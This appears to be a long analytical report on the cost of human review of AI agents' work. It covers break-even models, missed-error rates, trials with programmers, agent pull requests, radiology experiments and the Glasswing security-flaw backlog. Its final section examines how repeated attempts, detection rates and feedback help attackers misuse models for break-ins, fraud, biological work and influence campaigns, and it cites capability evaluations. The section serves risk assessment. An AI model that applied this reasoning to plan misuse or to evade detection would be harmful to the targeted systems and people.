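| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 68 | 44 | 57 |
| 3 | 76 | 38 | 58 |
| 5 | 92 | 34 | 63 |

For B, further attempts always help, though by less each time. For A, every attempt after the first wastes a review. C is probably closer to most real agents. After one rejection, its chance of success falls to 29%, still above the break-even rate of 20%. After two, most of the remaining tasks are hard, so its chance falls to 14%, below break-even, and the person should take over.

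A selector can reduce the number of reviews by choosing one attempt for the person to check. The cheapest version of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector raised success by 8.5 percentage points for $0.97 per task. If a reviewer applied the same standard as the benchmark's tests, the higher success rate would save 8.5 minutes on a 100-minute task, or $8.50 at $60 an hour.

Reviewers can also save time by checking less often within a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. An agent can do several steps in a row, and a person checks only the last output and asks for a new attempt until one is right. In the paper's example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. If each step is handled separately, the fastest option is for the person to do the first two and the agent to do the third, for a total of 35.4 units.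 If the agent does all three, it succeeds only 26% of the time, partly because it is bad at the middle step. But each check takes only 4 units, so the average total falls to 15.6.

This result assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent always failed on the same 74% of jobs, the person would have to stop after one attempt and do those jobs the other way. The average would then be 30.3, so the saving would shrink from about 20 units to five. The model also assumes that checking the final output of a three-step chain takes no longer than checking a single step, and that this check reveals mistakes in all three steps. That is plausible for a program with good tests, but much less so for a report whose conclusions depend on data the agent fetched in the first step.

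### Errors the reviewer misses

So far the reviewer has caught every wrong output. If the reviewer misses a share m of them, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m).

If the agent is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the reviewer misses 30% of wrong outputs (m = 30%), 3.2% of accepted outputs are wrong. Reducing that to 0.1% would require a reviewer who misses no more than 0.9% of wrong outputs. With p = 0.99, the reviewer could miss almost 10% and meet the same target, so improving the agent may be easier than finding a near-perfect reviewer.

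Adding reviewers takes a lot of time. Four people who each miss 30% of errors, independently of one another, would together miss 0.8%. If each reviewed only what the previous one had accepted, reviewing and redoing the work would take about 85 of the original 100 minutes. Real reviewers would probably miss some of the same errors, so even four might not reach the target.

Whether to review at all depends on the cost of an error. Let L be the cost of a wrong output that takes effect, measured in minutes of work. For simplicity, suppose that the person makes no mistakes when working by hand and never rejects correct work. The average costs are then:

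- Accepting the agent's output without review costs (1 − p)L.
- Reviewing it costs R + (1 − p)(1 − m)H + (1 − p)mL.
- Doing the task by hand costs H.

With H = 100, R = 20, p = 0.9 and m = 30%, skipping the review is best if an error does harm equivalent to less than about six and a half hours of work. Review is best between that point and about 40 hours. Above 40 hours, the missed errors do too much harm, and doing the task by hand is best. If the agent improves to p = 0.99, the limits rise to about 49 and 440 hours, so an error that used to justify a review may no longer do so, even though it does just as much harm.

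### Choosing which outputs to review

A company can also review only some outputs. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each and misses 30% of the errors. The table compares four policies. For the third, suppose also that one output in ten contains a risky action, such as a large payment, and that these outputs are wrong as often as the others but account for 80% of the possible damage.

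| Policy | Outputs reviewed | Hours of review | Wrong outputs caught | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 333 | 70 | 70% |
| Review a random 10% | 100 | 33 | 7 | 7% |
| Review risky actions only | 100 | 33 | 7 | 56% |
| Review what an automatic score flags | 532 | 177 | 57 | 57% |

The last row assumes the score flags 82% of wrong outputs and half of correct ones, which is close to how GPT-5.5 did as a judge in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

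Reviewing every output requires enough reviewers, and they must stay as careful on the thousandth output as on the first. If they start to skim, R falls but m rises, and a record of completed reviews won't show the change.

Random sampling prevents little damage directly, and is mainly useful for measuring the error rate and finding faults that repeat. If the same fault affects 50 of the 1,000 outputs, a 10% sample has about a 97% chance of exposing it. The company can then look for the other cases, but this only helps if the errors can still be corrected. If reviewers find no errors in 299 sampled outputs, the rate of errors they can detect is probably below 1%, but if they miss 30% of errors (m = 30%), the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

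Reviewing only risky actions gives the most protection per hour of review in this example, if the company can recognise a risky action before it takes effect. A rule can easily hold back every refund above €1,000 or every command that deletes a directory. But a €40 refund to the wrong customer looks like any other refund, and thousands of these could add up to a serious loss.

An automatic score has to separate good work from bad on the agent's actual tasks. The score in the table saves almost half of the reviewing time but lets 18 wrong outputs through unreviewed. A score may also stop working when the agent changes, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did. A company that relies on one should therefore also review a random sample of the outputs it doesn't flag. The policies combine well, and holding risky actions for approval while sampling the rest seems a sensible default for an agent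 whose other mistakes are easy to correct.

### Measured review times in GDPval

The best-known measurements of H and R come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared the models' results with a professional's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional needed 404 minutes on average (H), which would cost $361 at median wages. A review (R) took 109 minutes and cost $86. The break-even success rate, R/H, is therefore about 27% for time and 24% for money.

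The paper compares three scenarios. The first counts only the model's time. In the second, an expert reviews one attempt and does the task themselves if it isn't good enough. In the third, the expert keeps asking for new attempts. An attempt counts as a success if the graders prefer it to the professional's work.

| Model | Success rate | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts | Cost reduction, one attempt | Cost reduction, repeated attempts |
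|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task. When the expert reviewed one GPT-5 attempt, the average task took 360 minutes instead of 404, or 11% less. GPT-4o was the fastest model by itself, but its success rate was below break-even, so using it made the expert slower. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the claim that leading models are roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but added that the comparison leaves out the human work needed in a real setting.

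The figures for repeated attempts are the least reliable. They match the formula for unlimited attempts with the average success rate used for p, which treats every task as equally hard for the model. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, like agent A, a second attempt would raise the average time to 429 minutes, which is slower than working without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error that instead overstates the time, since an expert who rejects an attempt can improve the instructions and will review the next one faster.

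The standard for success is also stricter than many users need. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a user redid only the work in those two categories, the success rate would be about 82% and the speed-up about 2.2×.

About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would be dangerous or harmful in real use. These made up just under 2% of all GPT-5's attempts. If reviewers missed 30% of them, and each one missed did harm equivalent to more than about 130 hours of work, the losses would outweigh the 44 minutes saved per task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

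The 109 minutes may not be typical of reviews elsewhere. Graders compared at least two pieces of work, which takes longer than reading one. But they could also spot faults more easily because they had a professional's version to compare against, which a reviewer at work wouldn't have. Even so, two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so one person's approval was far from conclusive. The analysis also leaves out the time a company would spend reviewing a professional's work, which makes the agent look worse by comparison.

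### Later models and the limit set by review

Patwardhan and colleagues kept the same review times and savings in a later version of the paper, so the published cost analysis stops at GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals on 84.9% of tasks. With that rate, GPT-5's running time and the same review time, the formula gives about 175 minutes per task, a speed-up of 2.3×. The comparison slightly favors GPT-5.5, because its 84.9% includes ties and GPT-5's 39.0% doesn't.

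More recent results can't go into the formula. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings for a successor benchmark. These rank models against each other but don't measure how often an expert would accept their work. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

A better model can't raise the speed-up much further. If a review always takes 109 minutes, even a perfect, instant agent would be only 3.7 times as fast as the professional. Review accounts for 30% of the total time with GPT-5 and 62% with GPT-5.5. Once review takes most of the time, a company gains more from making work easier to check than from a higher success rate. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* recommends setting clear goals and finding quicker ways to evaluate the result, and argues that expertise in the subject helps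 with both.

Companies may not see even these savings. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that models matched the experts soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

### Verification as the scarce input

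Some economists expect human checking to become the main limit on what agents can usefully do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result rises because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. The paper predicts that companies will deploy unverified work rather than slow down.

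The temptation to skip review could be strong. At GPT-5.5's success rate on GDPval, skipping it would cut the time per task from about 175 minutes to less than five, but would let through the 15% of outputs that were worse than a professional's. As agents take on longer tasks, checking time may not grow faster than the time it takes to do the tasks. The break-even rate depends on the ratio R/H, so it stays the same if a task that takes twice as long to do also takes twice as long to check. Longer GDPval tasks were harder for the models, though, which is a separate reason to expect smaller savings on them.

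The person who decides how carefully to check may also not be the one who pays for the errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it and check the result. The worker's net gain from checking with effort s is

(1 − p)((b + ℓ)w − c)φ(s) − v(s).

Here b and ℓ are the worker's benefit from a success and loss from a failure, w is the worker's own success rate, and c is the effort of redoing the task. If s is the effort put into checking, φ(s) is the share of errors that checking catches, which rises more and more slowly as s increases, and v(s) is the cost of that effort.

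In the paper's default example, the agent succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose a worker needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task and 1 to check the agent's output thoroughly, but the check catches only one error in six. Doing the task by hand is worth 2.0 to this worker, and delegating it without any check is worth 3.1. Delegating without a check lowers the value of the work to the institution from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker would still choose it if their loss from a failure doubled.

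The worker's behavior changes abruptly when doing the task by hand takes 1.4 units of effort. If it took slightly less, they would do it by hand every time, and if it took slightly more, they would delegate it every time and check nothing. A better agent also weakens the incentive to check, because the gain from checking is proportional to 1 − p. In this model, workers can skip checks even if they are neither lazy nor too trusting, so training them to be less trusting may not be enough. An employer could instead make checking easier or assign it to someone whose job depends on finding errors.

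### Costs the models leave out

These models treat m as fixed, but reviewers' attention varies. A reviewer who sees one error in a hundred outputs may search less carefully than one who sees an error in every ten, so m could rise as the agent improves. Reviews also interrupt other work, which takes up time beyond the review itself. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to get back to other work after each 20-minute review, R is 30 minutes and the break-even rate in the first example rises from 20% to 30%.

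These numbers can rise or fall as people gain or lose skill. Reviewers get faster as they learn an agent's typical mistakes. But people who stop doing a task may become slower at it and worse at judging it, which raises both H and m. Junior employees may never acquire the skill, which would become a problem years later, when the company needs to replace its senior reviewers.

L depends on who is liable for the work as well as on the damage an error does. A tax adviser who approves a wrong return may lose clients or a licence over an error that costs the client little. In an MIT Sloan article on the economics of verification, the researcher Catalini says he expects companies to profit from understanding and underwriting such risks, a business he calls "liability as a service". The buyer would pay a known fee instead of facing an uncertain L, but the seller would still have to find the errors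 or pay for them.

The models also leave out any work on the output after someone accepts it, although that work may go on for years. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes this problem for scientific papers. An author structures an argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. When an agent writes the work, there may be no human author who ever understood it. Suppose an agent with a 90% success rate writes a program and saves a programmer 70 minutes out of 100. If each later change takes 15 minutes longer because nobody on the team wrote the code, five changes add more time than the agent saved.

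## Measurements of human review in practice

The cost models depend on how long a review takes (R) and what share of errors the reviewer misses (m). The best evidence comes from programming, where agents already submit a lot of work for review, and from radiology, where researchers can plant errors and count how many the readers catch.

### Two trials with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated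 that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of the programmers read every line of AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup, so they would have been slower with AI even if review had taken no time. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, which the break-even formula p > R/H leaves out. One programmer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and starting again by hand.

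These models are long out of date, and the programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for the AI to contribute. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew better. The finding that they misjudged their own speed may stay relevant longer, since many companies estimate AI's benefit by asking staff how much time it saves.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour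 probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Most of these problems remove the tasks and people that benefit most from AI, so the true time saving was probably larger. Timing tasks also became harder because programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and those who used several agents at once couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken.

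### Pull requests written by agents

Most field data on reviews of agents' work come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone can review before merging them into the main code. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), open-source projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of those written by people. The maintainers in METR's re-check would have merged only about 23% of agents' patches. The rate for pull requests may be higher partly because people can revise them after a review and may filter out an agent's bad work before submitting it.

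An acceptance rate is a poor estimate of p because reviewers can reject pull requests for reasons other than faulty code. Most rejections in the Claude Code study were due to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one study in which abandonment by reviewers was among the main causes of rejection, and another in which most rejected pull requests were closed without any comments on specific lines of code. Reviewers may not have evaluated the code in some of these cases.

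The time between opening and merging a pull request is an equally poor estimate of R, because it includes waiting. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) predicted acceptance well from information available at submission, but not the time to merge or the number of comments, which seem to depend largely on the team's habits and on who is available. Active time is harder to find in the data. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google, where an average change takes its author about 60 minutes of work between sending it for review and submitting it. This figure excludes the reviewer's time.

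Reviews can also limit how much a company gains from agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its developers adopted AI under a "2x" mandate. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. As the number of pull requests outgrew the reviewers' capacity, the queue for substantive reviews slowed and never regained its earlier speed. If a team can review 100 pull requests a week but receives 110, it will have 520 waiting after a year.

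The company kept pace by sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review. Since this shortened the wait for many, the 20% probably understates the delay. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the vendor Faros AI that also show slower review. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. However, their pull requests were 154% larger on average, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways.

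### Defects after the merge

If hurried reviews let through more bad code, projects should later have to fix or undo more of it. The company with the 2x mandate saw no such increase, and the share of its pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 5% of human merges needed a fix, for example, about 8% of agents' merges would. The same agent wrote 70% of these fixes, though someone may still have had to review them.

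Differences between agents may matter more than the average. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that the odds that a project would undo a merged change were half the human level for the best agent and 1.31 times the human level for the worst. It also found no more security weaknesses in agents' pull requests than in human ones, perhaps because people gave the agents well-defined tasks. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found new quality problems, some severe. Larger changes had more problems, and adjusting for size removed most of the differences between agents.

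*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same public dataset disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger, more often accepted or more work to review, depending on which agents and projects they include.

Reviewers who want to focus on the riskiest changes have few signs to identify them by. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that merges that later needed a fix looked almost the same when they were merged as those that didn't. The clearest warning sign was the number of separate edits the pull request had taken.

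*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and the errors that only a person would catch become fewer as AI reviewers improve. The stable rate of undone changes at the company with the 2x mandate lends this some support. But developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem and considers it serious enough, so the rate could miss many errors. The paper also calls AI reviews deterministic, but the repeated-run experiments showed that a model's outputs can vary even with randomness set to zero. An analysis of 1.02 million pull requests, cited in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), found that AI agents sometimes sped up review decisions but didn't improve the quality of the reviews.

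### How many AI errors reviewers catch

Later fixes reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed, but m also depends on how many they caught, and projects rarely record that number. Experiments can measure both. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several from medicine.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In another experiment, ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marks suspicious areas. The table shows how both groups did when the AI was wrong. The last column is 100% minus the share of correct readings.

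| Reviewers | AI's error | Correct readings despite the error | Correct readings for comparison | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 19.8% | 79.7% with a correct suggestion | 80% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 24.8% | 81.3% with a correct suggestion | 75% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 45.5% | 82.3% with a correct suggestion | 55% |
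| Screening readers | Cancer not marked | 39% | 71% without AI | 61% |

The first three values of m are somewhat too high, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. Even so, they are far above the 30% in the cost models' examples. If an agent is right 90% of the time and reviewers miss 55% of its errors, 5.8% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If they miss 80%, the share is 8.2%, only slightly below the 10% without review.

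Sánchez warns against applying these numbers directly to clinics. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The screening experiment was small and also used an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong.

Of the cancers the AI did not mark, the screening readers missed 29% when they worked alone and 61% when they worked with the AI. Seeing the AI's output first seems to have made them worse at finding these cancers. A reviewer could avoid this by forming an opinion before looking at the output, but for many tasks that means doing most of the work by hand, which brings R close to H.

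In one experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

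Reviewers can also fail to use good output, though the cost models assume they never reject correct work. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the physicians couldn't easily tell when the model was right. The trial didn't test this explanation.

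### Rare errors and fading skills

People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so m may rise as an agent improves. Measuring this takes many reviews. Of the 1,080 ratings the 27 radiologists gave, 324 were of mammograms with wrong suggestions. If only 1% of the suggestions had been wrong, the experiment would have needed 32,400 ratings to include 324 of these.

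A company can measure m in its own work by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. Planting errors also gives reviewers more to find, which may keep them alert, but it gives them more outputs to check.

Reviewers may also lose skill as they get used to the AI's help. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI that points out adenomas, the doctors found them in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

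### The backlog of AI-found security flaws

In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives its partners access to its Mythos model to search for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers. A public dashboard by Anthropic (2026) shows how far this work had got by 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
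|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unreviewed findings | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a scanner whose findings maintainers can review themselves. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review. Skipping that review lets Anthropic report faster but moves the work to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

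Estimates differ on how many of the flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives 4,866 as the number of other flaws reported to maintainers, which would mean 4% were fixed. Anthropic's own figure is 629. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), it also includes flaws for which maintainers have released a patch but which the ledger doesn't mark as fixed. This larger number, 12% of the reports, seems the better measure of progress. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may help explain its harsh tone, but most of the reported flaws remain unpatched by either count.

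An earlier version of the dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones on 22 May. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported but unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the period's average rate of about three patches a day, clearing this backlog would take almost four years even with no new reports. The rate may well improve, because patches take time to write and many of the reports were recent.

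Reviewing a report can take much longer than producing it. In May, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings, and only one was a security flaw, of low severity. Of 34 later reports he examined, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor flaws and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck. Even if all nine are real, he will have reviewed about 2.3 of these reports for every real flaw.

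Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings are valid covers only findings reviewed by the outside firms, so it doesn't necessarily contradict these results. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the figure also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers still spend time on such findings, which don't lead to a patch. KIberblick, which runs its own much smaller search, checks every finding and adds reproducible evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

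AI can't yet do all of the fixing either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious, complicated flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program otherwise behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Simpler flaws are probably easier to fix, but someone who knows the project still has to check the patches.

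### A screening trial where AI reduced the workload

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows that AI can also save reviewers a lot of time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

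| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interim results showed radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Two readings per woman is standard, so this implies about 1.1 with AI, with about one mammogram in nine needing a second reader. The 12% drop in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the result is good evidence that the lighter workload didn't lead to many more missed cancers. According to ecancer, the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

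The higher detection rate is consistent with the experiment in which AI made readers miss more of the cancers it hadn't marked. AI can make readers better at finding the cancers it marks and worse at finding those it misses, and the overall result depends on how many there are of each.

Several features of the task made the saving possible. Each radiologist had to answer a narrow question and could check a marked area quickly. The number of mammograms depended on how many women came to be screened, so the AI couldn't create a flood of extra work as it did for the maintainers. The AI also replaced a second reading that the screening program already paid for, while every mammogram still had at least one human reader. That reader was important because the AI didn't give every cancer the highest score. In Norwegian data, the version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers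 found at screening. The other cancers, about one in eight, would be among the mammograms that only one radiologist read.

The developers had trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations, and the trial followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. Hospitals don't always use AI systems that have been tested this carefully. Sánchez describes one for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before any independent evaluation. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time had no good way to discover these error rates.

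Even a system with known error rates needs new measurements when it moves to another clinic. In a simulation with British screening data, Google's mammography AI cut reading time by 32% when it replaced the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test in which 12 sites ran the AI on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. These mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to readjust the AI's threshold for suspicious cases.

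## Risk assessment: when the best of many attempts is the right measure

Hospitals and companies need an AI system to work almost every time they use it, but someone who misuses one may need it to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker's agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices them, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds (the attacker's pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The defender stops 98% of attempts but has only a 13% chance of stopping all 100 (the defender's pass^100). To raise that chance to 95%, the defender would have to stop 99.95% of attempts.

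Attackers can also usually make many attempts, since they rarely have to undo a failed one. How much this helps them depends on the risk of detection, the cost, and whether the attempts fail for the same reason.

### Detection, shared failures and cost

Suppose each failed attempt also has a 5% chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. An attempt now ends in success 2% of the time and in detection 4.9% of the time (0.98 × 0.05). The attacker's overall chance of success is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.049), or 29%, even with unlimited attempts. This is the ceiling formula from the theory section, with the detection rate in place of the false-acceptance rate.

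The table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on one randomly chosen system.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a failure alerts the defender | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every system | 0% | 87% |
| 2% on every system | 5% | 29% |
| 2% on every system | 10% | 17% |
| 10% on a fifth of systems, 0% on the rest | 0% | 20% |
| 10% on a fifth of systems, 0% on the rest | 5% | 14% |

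Doubling the detection rate from 5% to 10% helps the defender about as much as halving the attacker's success rate.

The average success rate is 2% in every row, but in the last two the agent can't break into most systems no matter how often it tries. That limit protects a particular company better than companies in general. An attacker who doesn't care which system they get into can try 100 different ones once each, and in every row has an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Attackers can also learn from their failures, in which case later attempts are more likely to succeed than these formulas assume.

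At $50 per attempt and a 2% success rate, an attacker spends an average of $2,500 per success. With a 5% detection rate, the attacker is also detected about 2.5 times per success. If a detection only closes an account that costs $10 to replace, this adds about $25 per success, and the 29% limit on the attacker's chance of success no longer applies because the attacker can start again. If a detection leads to an arrest, it may deter the attacker completely.

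### Which attackers can recognise a success

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a computer can tell, because a successful attempt gives them access. An attacker with a private copy of the software can also fail thousands of times without alerting anyone.

Benchmarks can define success more strictly than an attacker would. ExploitGym tests whether agents can turn 869 known software flaws into working break-ins. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a break-in counts only if the agent used the flaw it was given. An attacker would be satisfied with a break-in through any flaw.

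Biological work gives much poorer feedback. OpenAI expects that a malicious user would probably need repeated, tailored help with problems at several steps. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model's advice is right 80% of the time at each. The advice would be right at all ten steps only 11% of the time. Someone who could check each step immediately would ask again after a mistake. A novice who sees only the final result would need about nine complete tries on average. Each try could take weeks, and after a failure the novice wouldn't know which step had gone wrong.

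Even experts may not recognise a success. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In one test, the model gave the first response that SecureBio had ever awarded full marks, but its experts had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability, so whether it would work in practice is uncertain. Still, a skilled team with a laboratory could check far more of a model's suggestions than a novice could, so extra attempts would help the team more.

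A fraudster knows an attempt has worked when the money arrives. If messages cost almost nothing and victims pay within a day, the cost per success matters more than whether any one person falls for the fraud. A fraud that requires months of building trust gives slower feedback, and each failure wastes more work.

Influence campaigns are harder still to judge, because view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports the median of eight attempts at simulated campaigns. The median makes sense here because a real campaigner couldn't reliably tell which of eight campaigns had worked best. A version with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range for Anthropic's higher risk tier. Anthropic nevertheless called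 the result inconclusive, because Claude played the campaign's targets and real people might react differently.

The most suitable measure therefore varies by threat:

| Threat | Feedback after an attempt | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that the attacker can test privately | Immediate and free | pass@k for a large k, and cost per success |
| Breaking into a monitored network | Immediate, but failures may raise an alarm | pass@k, adjusted for detection |
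| Mass fraud | Quick, from the victims who pay | Cost per success |
| Biological misuse by a novice | Slow, costly and ambiguous | pass@1 for the whole procedure |
| Influence campaigns | Quick but ambiguous | pass@1, or the median result |

### How many attempts evaluators make

Evaluators of cyber skills often make four to twelve attempts per task, but they count the results differently. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Anthropic made ten attempts at each flaw, five of them with a reminder to keep going if the model stopped early. Mythos 5.1 fully exploited the flaw in 222 of the 410 attempts, or 54%. OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any one succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

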